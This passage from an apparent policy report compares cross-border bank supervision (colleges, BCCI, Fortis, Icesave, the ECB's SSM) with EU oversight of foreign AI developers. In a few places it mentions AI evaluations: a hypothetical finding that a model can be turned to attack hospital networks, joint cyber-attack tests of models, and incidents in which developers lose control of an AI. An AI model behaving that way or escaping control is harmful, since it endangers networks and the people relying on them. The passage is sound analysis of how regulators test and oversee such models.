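The home supervisor also puts together a yearly examination programme from the members' own plans. It lists who will examine what and when, so a bank doesn't get two inspections of the same computer system in the same month. One supervisor can take over a task from another if both agree. If they can't agree, the home supervisor only has to tell the EBA.

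The EBA's *Supervisory Convergence* (2026) reports that the colleges it monitors spent much of their time in 2025 on stress tests, cyber risk and preparations for new capital rules. They discussed inspection results and found repeated weaknesses in banks' data and their control over outside suppliers. This work is useful but fairly routine. The European Commission was less satisfied with how colleges shared early-warning figures, and gave this as one reason for the new rules.

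Most information passes through the home supervisor, which forwards each member's information to the others. If the home supervisor thinks something is irrelevant to a particular member, it must still give that member the key points so the member can judge for itself. This safeguard is sensible, but it only works for information that someone has already shared.

In an emergency, a host supervisor must alert the home supervisor "without undue delay", and the home supervisor must alert the EBA and the affected host supervisors. The rules don't set a limit in hours, whereas the deadline that ABANCA missed was two hours.

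### How does a college agree on a bank's capital?

An EU college's main decision is about capital, and it follows the procedure in Article 113 of the banking directive. In the earlier example of a French bank with a subsidiary in Warsaw, the ECB is the home supervisor and the Polish supervisor is the host. Suppose the subsidiary has €20 billion of risk-weighted assets. The ECB thinks it needs extra capital of 1.5% on top of the general minimum, or €300 million, while the Polish supervisor wants 2.5%, or €500 million.

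1. On 1 February the ECB sends the Polish supervisor a report on the risks of the whole group. This starts a four-month period for reaching a joint decision, which ends on 1 June.
2. The Polish supervisor contributes its own assessment of the subsidiary, and the ECB has to take it into account.
3. If the two agree on, say, 2%, they write down their full reasons and the ECB sends the decision to the parent bank. The decision binds both supervisors.
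4. If they disagree, either can ask for the EBA's advice. They don't have to follow the advice, but must explain any significant departure from it.
5. Either can instead refer the dispute to the EBA for a binding decision, as long as it does so before the four months are up. Both then have to wait for the EBA, which has one month to decide.
6. If nobody has referred the dispute by 1 June, each supervisor decides for its own part. The ECB sets the requirement for the group as a whole, and the Polish supervisor sets the one for the subsidiary.

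The Polish supervisor can therefore insist on its €500 million unless the ECB refers the dispute to the EBA in time. The ECB might well do so, because capital that has to stay in Warsaw can't cover losses in Paris. EU law also requires the supervisors to update the decision every year, so the argument can start again the following February.

Outside the EU, colleges have no comparable way to settle a dispute. The Basel Committee's principles are guidelines, and members normally rely on memoranda of understanding, which can't override national secrecy laws. A non-EU host can contribute to an EU college's work on capital but isn't bound by the outcome. The committee acknowledges that a home supervisor may face legal barriers to sharing information in a crisis, when hosts need it most.

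### BCCI: nobody in charge of the whole bank

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had its holding company in Luxembourg and its main banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but its managers ran it from London. Different firms audited different parts of the group until late 1987, when BCCI appointed Price Waterhouse as its single auditor. This made it easier for supervisors to monitor the whole group. Their college first met in May 1988, according to a government answer in Hansard (1991), the record of the UK Parliament. The first members were supervisors from the UK, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Spain, and others joined later.

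Supervisors closed the bank three years later, on 5 July 1991, when it had about $20 billion in assets on paper, according to MEED's *Big bills still to be paid*. The Independent put the missing money at $10 billion. Leighton reported in *Rounding up the black sheep* that the bank owed its creditors more than £10 billion, though it still had assets to repay some of this.

Luxembourg was BCCI's home supervisor on paper, but most of the bank's business was abroad and Luxembourg's officials couldn't supervise the group as a whole. BCCI's managers were in London, close to the Bank of England, which also knew that BCCI had been in court in Florida over drug money. An inquiry by Lord Justice Bingham found that the Bank of England still relied for too long on Luxembourg to take the lead, according to the government's summary in Hansard (1992).

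The auditors and the majority shareholder, the government of Abu Dhabi, had uncovered much of the fraud but had not told the Bank of England clearly enough. The Bank grasped its scale only when Price Waterhouse sent it a full report in June 1991. Bingham thought the report should not have surprised the Bank, which had earlier leads that it didn't pursue vigorously.

The college may have had useful evidence well before the closure. In a question recorded in Hansard (1991), the MP Diane Abbott referred to a September 1990 Price Waterhouse report that the college had commissioned. Bingham's inquiry covered only the British authorities, so it is hard to tell how well the supervisors shared what they knew. In the House of Lords, the Labour peer Lord Peston rejected poor communication as the main explanation and blamed the Bank of England. He had a point, because a college can't do much if the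 member best placed to act waits for someone else to do it.

Closing BCCI raised another problem because national insolvency laws differed. Under British and Luxembourg law, all of a failed bank's creditors worldwide could claim from the same pool of assets. American law gave creditors of a US branch first claim on the bank's assets in the United States. The BIS's *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992) used BCCI to study what these differences mean for supervisors.

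Suppose a bank owes $1 billion worldwide and has $500 million in assets left. If all creditors shared equally, each would get 50 cents on the dollar. But if the US branch owes $100 million and $90 million of the assets are in the United States, the branch's creditors get 90 cents on the dollar. The other creditors, who are owed $900 million, share the remaining $410 million and get about 46 cents. If the American supervisor heard about the trouble early and made the bank move another $10 million to the branch, the branch's creditors would be repaid in full and the others would get about 44 cents.

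Supervisors call this *ring-fencing*. It gives a home supervisor a reason to keep quiet, since a warning to one host can leave less money for everyone else. A better reason for secrecy, noted by the BIS, is that news of a closure could reach people connected with the bank, who might withdraw their own money first.

### Fortis: the same facts, two conclusions

Fortis was a Belgian-Dutch bank and insurer. In 2007 it joined two other banks in buying the Dutch bank ABN AMRO and paid €24 billion for its share, just as credit was becoming harder to get. A year later, other banks no longer wanted to lend to it. On 28 September 2008 the governments of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to invest a total of €11.2 billion, each in the part of the bank in its own country.

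The joint rescue lasted five days. On 3 October the Dutch government bought the group's Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion instead of making the €4 billion investment it had promised. Belgium took over the rest of the bank and arranged to sell most of it to the French bank BNP Paribas.

The Belgian authority was the lead supervisor of Fortis, and the Dutch central bank was the most important host supervisor. The Belgians could see that the group was losing its funding, and the Dutch had examined the ABN AMRO takeover before their finance minister approved it. The two authorities had also worked together for years. Even so, a 2010 Basel Committee study found that they assessed the bank's situation differently and disagreed about how urgent it was.

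More meetings would probably not have saved the arrangement, because the governments had not agreed in advance who would pay if Fortis failed. They had to negotiate over a weekend with their own taxpayers' money. Once the first deal failed to calm the markets, the Dutch government had good reason to secure the Dutch part of the bank before losses grew.

### Icesave: savers in two countries, a supervisor in a third

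Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, opened an online savings business called Icesave through branches in Britain in October 2006 and in the Netherlands in May 2008. Because Iceland belongs to the European Economic Area, the bank could open these branches without a new licence, and the Icelandic supervisor remained responsible for the bank's soundness. The British and Dutch authorities had the power mainly to check whether the branches had enough cash.

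Landsbanki collapsed on 7 October 2008, in the same week as Iceland's two other big banks. About 300,000 British savers had around £4.5 billion in its Icesave accounts, and more than 100,000 Dutch savers had about €1.7 billion. Iceland's guarantee scheme was supposed to cover roughly the first €20,000 of each account, which came to almost €4 billion, or around 40% of Iceland's annual GDP. Britain and the Netherlands paid their savers first and then tried to recover the money from Iceland. Britain also used a law on terrorism and national security to freeze Landsbanki's British assets.

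An inquiry for the Icelandic parliament found that the central bank had warned ministers in February 2008 that the country's banks were in danger. In August, however, Iceland's bank supervisor announced that the banks had passed its stress tests. Nout Wellink, the president of the Dutch central bank, later accused the Icelandic authorities of lying to him about Landsbanki's condition.

The host supervisors knew enough to be worried. During 2008 the British supervisor tried to get Landsbanki to move Icesave into a British subsidiary, which would have brought the deposits under British supervision and the British guarantee scheme, but the move didn't happen in time. The Dutch supervisor accepted the new branch three months after the warning in Reykjavik, although it had little power to refuse.

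Iceland had reason to keep quiet. Foreign savings were one of the bank's few remaining sources of money. A warning to London or The Hague could have started a run, and the Icelandic state was too small to rescue the bank. But because of the delay, thousands of Dutch people put their savings into a bank that Iceland's own authorities doubted would survive.

### Why do supervisors share bad news late?

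In February 2009 a group of experts led by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, told the European Commission that national supervisors had not been willing to discuss their banks' weaknesses frankly and early enough, and that host supervisors had no good way to challenge a home supervisor's decisions. The group recommended colleges for all major cross-border banks and an EU authority that could settle disputes. The EBA's role in capital decisions follows from that recommendation.

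Katia D'Hulster, a World Bank specialist in bank supervision, was more sceptical about colleges in *Cross border banking supervision* (2011). She found that cooperation breaks down as a bank weakens unless the countries have agreed in advance how to handle its failure and share the costs. Improving how colleges work can't fix this, because the supervisors are acting in their own countries' interests.

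An example shows why the agreement on costs matters. A home supervisor learns that a bank has a serious problem. If the bank fails, the home country will bear 40% of the losses and the host countries 60%. If the supervisor tells the hosts now, they can deal with the problem together at a total cost of €1 billion. If it waits, there is a 50% chance that the bank recovers at no cost and a 50% chance that it collapses at a cost of €2.4 billion, so the expected cost of waiting is €1.2 billion.

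With the losses split 40/60 whatever happens, the home country pays €400 million if its supervisor speaks up and can expect to pay €480 million if it waits, so the supervisor should speak up. But if there is no agreement on the split, the hosts use the warning to ring-fence the bank's assets in their own countries, which raises the home country's share to 70%.

| What the home supervisor does | Cost to home country | Cost to hosts | Total |
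|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the hosts, with an agreed split | €400 million | €600 million | €1 billion |
| Tells the hosts, who ring-fence assets | €700 million | €300 million | €1 billion |
| Waits (expected cost) | €480 million | €720 million | €1.2 billion |

Now the home country is better off if its supervisor waits, even though waiting costs the countries €200 million more in total. Nobody in this example is corrupt or incompetent. The hosts also act reasonably when they ring-fence, since they can't be sure the home country will treat their depositors fairly.

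The same 40% share can also lead a supervisor to do too little work. If a tougher examination would cost the home country €50 million and save all the countries combined €100 million, the home country's share of the savings would be only €40 million. Schüler (2003), in *Incentive Problems in Banking Supervision*, argued that a single European supervisor would solve this problem because it would count the losses in every country. He thought governments were unlikely to accept one and suggested clear agreements with penalties for breaking them as a more realistic option.

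The example leaves out reputation. Supervisors deal with each other for decades, and the home supervisor of one bank is often the host supervisor of another, so a supervisor that hides bad news from others may later find that they withhold it in return. This probably explains why colleges share as much as they do. Reputation matters least when a country's whole banking system is about to collapse, as Iceland's was, because its supervisor then cares more about the next few weeks than the next ten years.

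The incentive problem explains Icesave better than it explains the other failures. At Fortis, the supervisors had shared a good deal of information, and the lack of an agreement on costs caused most of the damage. At BCCI, the main British failure was to let Luxembourg lead the supervision and not follow up on warnings.

Some research, cited by the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), links cooperation between supervisors to greater stability, but only at relatively small cross-border banks. The Vienna Initiative, a forum on banking in central and eastern Europe, has pointed out that each college deals with a single banking group. A college's decisions can still affect other banks and countries that have no seat in it, and better cooperation within the college wouldn't fix this.

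### What changed when the ECB became a supervisor?

If Fortis existed today, it would probably not need a college for its Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg banks, because all three countries are in the SSM. The Belgian and Dutch supervisors could still disagree, but they would do so inside the joint supervisory team or on the Supervisory Board.

For banking groups that also operate outside the participating countries, the ECB's role depends on where the parent bank is. When the parent is inside the SSM, the ECB chairs the college if it supervises the group, and the national supervisors concerned can attend as observers. When the parent is outside, the ECB can be a host. For example, Sweden's supervisor oversees the Swedbank group, while the ECB supervises Swedbank's large business in the Baltic countries. The ECB then has the same difficulty as any other host, which is that it relies on the Swedish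 supervisor for information about the parent.

A new Icesave would still be a problem. Iceland is outside the SSM, so its supervisor would remain the home supervisor of an Icelandic bank with a branch in Amsterdam. The Dutch supervisor would have a right to a seat in a college only if the branch counted as significant. One test is whether the branch holds more than 2% of the country's deposits, and Icesave had less than 1% of Dutch household savings. The supervisors can also consider the number of customers and the likely effect of a closure. If they can't agree within two months on whether the branch is significant, the host supervisor can decide for itself, but it may take another two months. The process could therefore last almost as long as Icesave was open in the Netherlands, which was just over four months.

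The euro area has also moved some way towards the advance agreement on costs that D'Hulster wanted. Its banks have paid about €80 billion into a common fund for dealing with failed banks. But deposit guarantee schemes are still national, so a government that may have to back its own scheme has reason to want capital kept in the local subsidiary, even when the ECB supervises the whole group.

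## How does each supervisor work with authorities outside the EU?

The ECB has written agreements with many foreign bank supervisors, and the largest foreign banks must put their EU subsidiaries under a company that EU authorities can supervise. The AI Office has no comparable power over foreign developers. It compares testing methods with AI institutes abroad. But most of the leading developers are American, and no US law requires them to hold a licence.

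### What the ECB agrees with foreign supervisors

Euro-area banks have subsidiaries and branches all over the world, so the ECB often needs information from supervisors who don't have to give it any. Article 8 of the SSM regulation lets it make "administrative arrangements" with them, in coordination with the EBA. According to Better Regulation's *Article 8 International relations* (2013), these arrangements can't create legal obligations for the EU or its member states. Most are memoranda of understanding, which set out in writing how two supervisors intend to cooperate.

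The ECB's *Memoranda of Understanding* page lists more than 30 documents, some of them with authorities inside the EU. There may be others, because the ECB publishes a memorandum only if its partner agrees. The ECB has at least two agreements with American authorities, a *Statement of Cooperation* (2020) with the three main federal bank supervisors and a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021) with the New York State Department of Financial Services.

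The New York memorandum is fairly typical. The two supervisors intend to:

- answer each other's requests for information, if the request explains the facts and why the information matters
- warn each other immediately if they learn of a looming crisis at a bank that operates in both places
- tell each other when a bank applies to open or buy a business in the other's territory, or loses its licence there
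- disclose, on request, penalties that they have not made public
- help with each other's inspections

Much of the ECB's arrangement with the New York authority is about confidentiality. Normally the ECB needs the authority's written consent before it passes information from New York to anyone else. But members of joint supervisory teams count as ECB staff, so a Portuguese supervisor on a team can read a New York document without that consent. The ECB can also send information to a national supervisor that needs it to supervise the same bank, as long as it reports this in its monthly notices to the New York authority.

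Either side can refuse to help for a long list of reasons, including a shortage of staff, and can end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

### How does the ECB inspect a subsidiary in New York?

Suppose a French bank has a subsidiary in New York, and the ECB wants to start checking its property loans on 1 June. Under the memorandum, this would take four steps:

1. By 1 May, the ECB tells the New York supervisor the purpose, scope and dates of the inspection and who will lead it. It can give less than a month's notice if the matter is urgent.
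2. The New York supervisor decides whether the ECB's inspectors work alone or together with its own staff.
3. The inspectors examine the loans, subject to the laws that apply in New York.
4. If the New York supervisor asks, the ECB gives it the relevant findings.

The ECB could perhaps still inspect the bank unannounced this way, but the New York supervisor would know in advance. The ECB's 2023 memorandum with Canada is similar but sets no minimum notice period, and each side reserves the right to accompany the other's inspectors.

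An inspection is an exercise of public power, so under international law the ECB needs the consent of the country concerned, which the bank can't give on its behalf. Kuiper, Roorda and Ryngaert (2025) argue in *Navigating Public International Law*, which the ECB sponsored, that the memoranda are a fragile basis for consent because they aren't binding. A new government could stop cooperating overnight, and inspectors who went ahead anyway might risk arrest. They found no case of either, so the problem is mostly theoretical for now. They also note that no foreign supervisor had yet used these agreements to inspect a bank in the EU, although they are supposed to work in both directions.

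If a foreign government refused an inspection, the ECB could order the parent bank in Paris to produce the subsidiary's records and threaten it with a periodic penalty, though there is no evidence that it has needed to. Ordering a foreign company directly is legally riskier. In 2018 a Dutch tribunal let the Dutch central bank order a foreign financial institution to hand over information because the institution did business in the Dutch market. A British tribunal took a stricter view of such orders in a 2023 competition case about German companies, but the Court of Appeal later overturned that ruling.

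Indirect orders have a limit too, because the other country can pass a law that forbids companies from handing records to foreign authorities. The bank would then have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

### Which foreign supervisors can join an EU college?

Under Article 116 of the banking directive, a non-EU supervisor can take part in an EU college only if every competent authority in the college considers its secrecy rules equivalent to the EU's. If the French bank bought a subsidiary in Brazil, the Polish supervisor could keep the Brazilian supervisor out by doubting that its secrecy rules were equivalent, even if the ECB was satisfied. The ECB must apply a similar equivalence test before it signs a memorandum.

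College members check, among other things, whether a foreign authority's officials must keep shared information confidential after they leave their jobs, whether they may use it only for supervision, and who else can get it. The EBA assesses many foreign authorities centrally, so each college doesn't have to do the whole assessment itself.

This test is strict, but a leak about a bank's losses could start a run. The drawback is that a college might have to work without the supervisor of an important subsidiary, perhaps in a country where the bank is taking its biggest risks.

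### Why do large foreign banks need an EU parent company?

The ECB also has to supervise foreign banks that operate in Europe. Under Article 21b of the banking directive, a non-EU group must put its EU banks and investment firms under a single EU parent company if it has at least two such firms and total EU assets of €40 billion or more.

Suppose an American group has a bank in Frankfurt with €25 billion in assets, a bank in Dublin with €10 billion and a branch in Paris with €8 billion. The total is €43 billion, so the two banks need a common EU parent. Without the branch, the total would be €35 billion, which is below the threshold, and the American parent could own each bank directly. The branch itself doesn't have to move under the EU parent.

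As an exception, a group can have two EU parents if its home country requires it to keep certain activities apart, or if a single parent would make the group harder to wind up.

When subsidiaries share an EU parent, a supervisor can set capital requirements for them as a group, check the parent's directors and see how losses at a subsidiary in Dublin would affect one in Frankfurt. If the American authorities stopped cooperating, there would still be a company in the EU with its own capital, managers and records.

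The National Bank of Belgium's *Memorandum of Cooperation between competent authorities* page explains that national authorities supervise foreign banks' EU branches under national rules, so one foreign group can have several supervisors in the EU, none of whom sees all of its business. The ECB and national supervisors agreed to cooperate more closely so that foreign groups' activities in the EU come under comprehensive supervision (ECB, 2024).

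### What must a foreign AI developer have in Europe?

Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a non-EU developer of general-purpose models needs only an *authorised representative*, whom it must appoint in writing before it puts a model on the EU market. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless their models pose systemic risk.

The representative must check that the developer has written the technical documentation and met its other duties. It must also keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, give the AI Office information on request and cooperate with its investigations. The AI Office can contact the representative instead of the developer.

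However, the representative doesn't need engineers, capital or a copy of the model, so a law firm in Brussels could do the job. Compared with the American bank's EU parent, the representative is closer to a contact point with legal duties.

One of the representative's duties could be quite useful. If the representative has reason to believe that the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the contract and immediately tell the AI Office why. But the developer chooses and pays the representative, which may know little more than the developer tells it. Ending the contract would also leave the AI Office without a contact in the EU until the developer found a new representative.

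Fines under Article 101 can also be difficult to collect, because they fall on the developer and not on its representative. If the developer has no money or property in the EU, the Commission might need a foreign court to collect the fine, and American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties.

This probably matters more for a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights for free and earns nothing in Europe than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which have Irish companies and could lose many European customers.

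### What can the AI Office tell a foreign regulator?

The Commission decision that created the AI Office also gave it international tasks, such as promoting the EU's approach to AI and supporting international agreements. Unlike promoting that approach, cooperating with foreign authorities on a dangerous model often requires sharing trade secrets.

Suppose the AI Office evaluates a model and finds a way to make it attack hospital networks. The British authorities would want to know, since their hospitals are exposed to the same model. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with a foreign regulatory authority where necessary and in line with international and trade agreements, but only if the Commission and that authority already have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees an "adequate" level of protection.

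The "adequate" protection that Article 78(5) requires sounds less demanding than the "equivalent" protection that banking law requires, and the Commission doesn't need the agreement of a whole college. The New York memorandum limits the use of confidential information to supervision, while Article 78(5) sets no such limit for foreign recipients. The Commission would be wise to write one into any arrangement, because a description of how to turn a model into a hacking tool would interest intelligence services as well as regulators.

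It is also unclear who counts as a "regulatory authority". The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does research and tests models, but it can't order developers to do anything. The US institute that helped start international work on AI testing was set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency. The Commission could read the term broadly, but a developer that wanted to protect its secrets might then go to court.

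The AI Office has some looser links with foreign bodies. The EU and the United States announced a dialogue between the office and the US institute in April 2024, and that November the office signed an arrangement with Singapore on AI safety that includes joint testing. No confidentiality arrangement under Article 78 with either Britain or the United States seems to be public. Without one, the Commission could still publish a general warning or share non-confidential information, but it would most need to protect the details that would help the British fix the hospital problem.

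### Ten members who compare their tests

The AI Office's main regular forum with foreign AI bodies is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's role as coordinator in December 2025. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

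The network has published the results of three joint tests:

- In the November 2024 pilot, members tested the same model on two software platforms and discussed how differences in method affected the results. The account on NIST's website concentrates on the method and not on how well the model did.
- The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).
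- The third, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks by themselves. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

A simple example shows why the members spend so much time on method. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a test network on each attempt. One institute gives it a single attempt and reports a 5% success rate. Another gives it ten attempts and counts any success. If the attempts are independent, the second institute will report:

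1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Both institutes are right, but a minister who saw only the two numbers might think they had tested different models.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and get a model to perform at its best, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). At about the same time, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible about their methods but hold back details that would help people misuse a model.

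The network looks a bit like a supervisory college because public bodies from several countries meet to discuss the same technology. But they do very different work:

| | Supervisory college | International Network |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One banking group | Methods for testing AI |
| Members | The authorities that supervise parts of the group | Public bodies from nine countries and the EU, many without enforcement powers |
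| What they share | Confidential information about the bank | Testing methods, tools and lessons from joint exercises |
| Joint decisions about a firm | Some, on capital in EU colleges | None |
| Who organises the work | The home supervisor | The United Kingdom |

The network's work could still make a future college for AI developers more useful, since supervisors can't easily discuss a model's dangers if they measure them differently. But the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, seems to have missed the second and third of the network's three tests. It isn't on the published lists of participants, including the one from UK AISI, though it was still a member in July 2026. China, where most of the other leading developers have their headquarters, isn't a member.

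### A host supervisor with no home supervisor

In banking terms, the EU is the home supervisor of Mistral and a host supervisor of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For Swedbank, the ECB can turn to the Swedish supervisor, which has legal powers over the whole group. The EU has no home supervisor to work with for the three American companies, because no American authority has a comparable legal duty to supervise AI developers and warn the AI Office about them.

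As a host supervisor, the AI Office has much stronger powers than the Dutch central bank had over Icesave. But it has difficulty finding out early enough that it needs to use them, because most of the people who would know are in California.

The US government can still intervene. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This gives the government some of a licensing authority's power. But a bank supervisor works from published rules, so foreign supervisors can tell what a licence means. The AI Office can't infer as much when the US government lets a model go on sale.

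Europeans and Americans can cooperate on a new technology when each side has an authority responsible for it. In 2026 the EBA and the New York supervisor signed a memorandum on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. It provides for quarterly information exchanges, cross-border inspections and cooperation in emergencies, according to PwC Legal. The Defiant's *NYDFS and European Banking Authority Sign Cross-Atlantic Stablecoin Supervision MoU* notes that the New York supervisor already licenses several of the companies and that both the EU and the United States have laws on stablecoins. The AI Office could copy much of the text, but it would first need an American authority with similar responsibilities to sign it.

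### Could the AI Office learn anything from the US arrangements?

Three American arrangements from 2026 could produce information that the AI Office would like to have.

According to Lawfare, an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. American officials could test a model during that time, but the AI Office might not get the developer's model report until the release. The American officials might therefore know about a danger several weeks before the AI Office does.

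There is no known arrangement for passing these test results to the AI Office. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration wouldn't release information about the framework to the public, so it is unlikely to volunteer the results to a foreign regulator.

The AI Office might have more success asking the developer for American testers' findings. If the testers gave the company a copy, the office could demand it under Article 91 of the AI Act as information it needs to assess compliance. This would work less well if the findings were classified, because the United States could then punish the company for handing them over.

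The other two arrangements come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

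An auditor's report could be more useful to the AI Office than another model test, because it might describe who can override a safety decision or whether staff follow the company's procedures. The office can't check these things for itself in California. The reports could be especially useful in Meta's case, since Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice but is part of the American arrangement.

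The accord doesn't have to give the AI Office access to the audit reports, since the office can again ask the companies for them. But the office can demand a report only if it needs it to check compliance with the AI Act, and a company could argue that an audit of its general controls goes beyond that. The first reports may also be hard to compare, because the companies are supposed to hire their auditors before the standards are due. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the more basic problem that giving outsiders access doesn't guarantee useful results.

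Christoph argues that regulators outside the EU can build on the AI Office's work if its enforcement produces useful information about models. The Commission would have to publish that information or share it with them under Article 78.

### What the Paris Call promises about incidents

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on the risks of advanced AI, which produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). One of the call's three commitments is about sharing information and early warnings.

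The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is cautiously worded. Its signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about serious ones, including cyber incidents and cases in which developers lose control of an AI. The information could pass between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments. The signatories will also explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help.

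The New York memorandum isn't binding either, but it is much more practical. It names contacts on each side, and the two supervisors intend to tell each other about a crisis immediately. The Paris Call doesn't specify whom to contact about a runaway AI agent or how quickly.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies as signatories on the first day and said that others could still join. A day later, the Dutch list had nine countries, after Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom joined, and nine companies, because it no longer included the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

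OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The European Commission isn't on either list, so the AI Office would have to rely on a member state such as France to pass on what it learned from other signatories.

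The Paris Call may not change much for incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, since both companies told the Commission about the break-ins of summer 2026 before they told the public. The Call would have made more difference if the US government had signed, because the government may learn of a danger during testing that the developer has missed or prefers not to mention.

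## Would the banking models suit the supervision of AI developers?

Studies of the SSM show fairly clearly that the ECB is stricter than national supervisors were. They show less clearly that this made banks safer. The SSM's permanent teams would be worth copying in the supervision of AI developers, but other parts of the model depend on conditions that hold for banks and only partly for AI. A supervisory college for each developer would face a more basic problem, because the country that matters most would have little reason to join.

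### Did the ECB make supervision stricter?

Banks reacted to ECB supervision before it began. In *The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism*, Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes compared 103 banks that were about to come under the ECB with 233 that would stay with national supervisors. They looked at how each group changed from 2011 to 2014, so that permanent differences between large and small banks wouldn't distort the result. The prospect of ECB supervision cut lending by 4.63% to 5.03% in 2013 and 2014. Large banks outside the euro area showed no similar drop.

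The banks that were moving to the ECB also raised their capital ratios by about 0.72 percentage points, from an average of 9.75% across the sample. They did this without raising more capital than the other banks. For example, a bank with €9.75 billion of capital and €100 billion of assets can reach 10.47% just by shrinking its assets to about €93 billion.

This shows what banks expected of the ECB. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) examines what the ECB did, using the German central bank's register of loans. Many German companies borrow from several banks, and the banks in the study used their own models to estimate how risky each loan was. This made it possible to compare estimates for the same company from a bank that moved to ECB supervision and one that stayed with the German supervisor. If the estimates diverged after the move, the change of supervisor was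 the likely reason.

Banks under the ECB raised their *risk weights*, which determine how much capital a loan requires, by about 7 percentage points compared with other banks. If the weight on a €100 million loan rises from 50% to 57%, a 10% capital requirement increases from €5 million to €5.7 million.

Before the SSM, the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks did for loans to the same company, even though the larger banks lost more on those loans. The German supervisor accepted this, and the gap closed under the ECB, which is very strong evidence of national leniency.

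The stricter supervision also had side effects. Banks under the ECB cut their lending to the same company by about 10% more than other banks did, and risky loans and bonds moved to smaller banks. The ECB-supervised banks' models also became worse at identifying which of the less risky loans would default. Haselmann and colleagues conclude that the ECB treats banks more equally but has less information about them, and that the overall effect on financial stability is unclear.

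Germany could be a special case because it has so many small banks for the risky loans to move to. But *Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2024) also found, using loan registers from 15 countries for 2012 to 2017, that ECB supervision reduced lending to risky companies. The paper linked the effect partly to differences in the ability and resources of national supervisors.

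### Did banks become safer?

A bank that turns away risky borrowers isn't necessarily safer, since it may have other problems. Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer (2026), in *The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers*, looked at safety more directly. They studied banks in 18 euro countries from 2010 to 2021, including 126 under ECB supervision. One of their measures was the *Z-score*:

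Z = (return on assets + capital ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

The Z-score shows roughly how far a bank's return would have to fall, in standard deviations, before losses used up its capital. If a bank earns a 1% return on its assets, has capital equal to 9% of its assets, and its return has a standard deviation of 2%, its Z-score is (1 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5.

Banks under ECB supervision had higher Z-scores and more capital, and their lending fluctuated less from year to year. Their share of bad loans didn't change significantly. The researchers also ran the analysis treating some other large banks as if they had moved to the ECB, and found no effect, which is reassuring. They still call their results descriptive, because the ECB doesn't choose its banks at random.

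In *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner studied looser cooperation, including colleges. They searched for agreements between 4,278 pairs of countries from 1995 to 2013 and calculated how well these agreements covered the foreign subsidiaries of 197 banks. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage was associated with a 24% higher Z-score, which would take the bank in the example from 5 to 6.2. The benefit was concentrated among the smaller international banks, possibly because the largest are too complex for cooperation to make much difference.

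The Z-score is calculated from the bank's own accounts, so a bank that hides its losses looks safer than it is. A strict supervisor who makes the bank report those losses can lower its score while making its depositors safer.

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) studies American banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining. The federal supervisors tend to be stricter, and it was largely a matter of luck which supervisor's turn came early in the 2008 crisis. Banks examined by federal supervisors at that point admitted more losses and reported less capital. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, a large increase given the average chance of 3.4%.

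Strict supervisors mostly closed banks that were already in trouble, and did so about a year sooner, so a simple count of failures misleadingly makes strict supervision look harmful. When these banks failed, the deposit insurer's losses were around 9% lower relative to the banks' assets. However, banks under stricter supervision also lent less during the crisis. An AI supervisor's record would be just as hard to interpret, because a year with many withdrawn models could mean that models had become more dangerous or that the supervisor had become better at its job.

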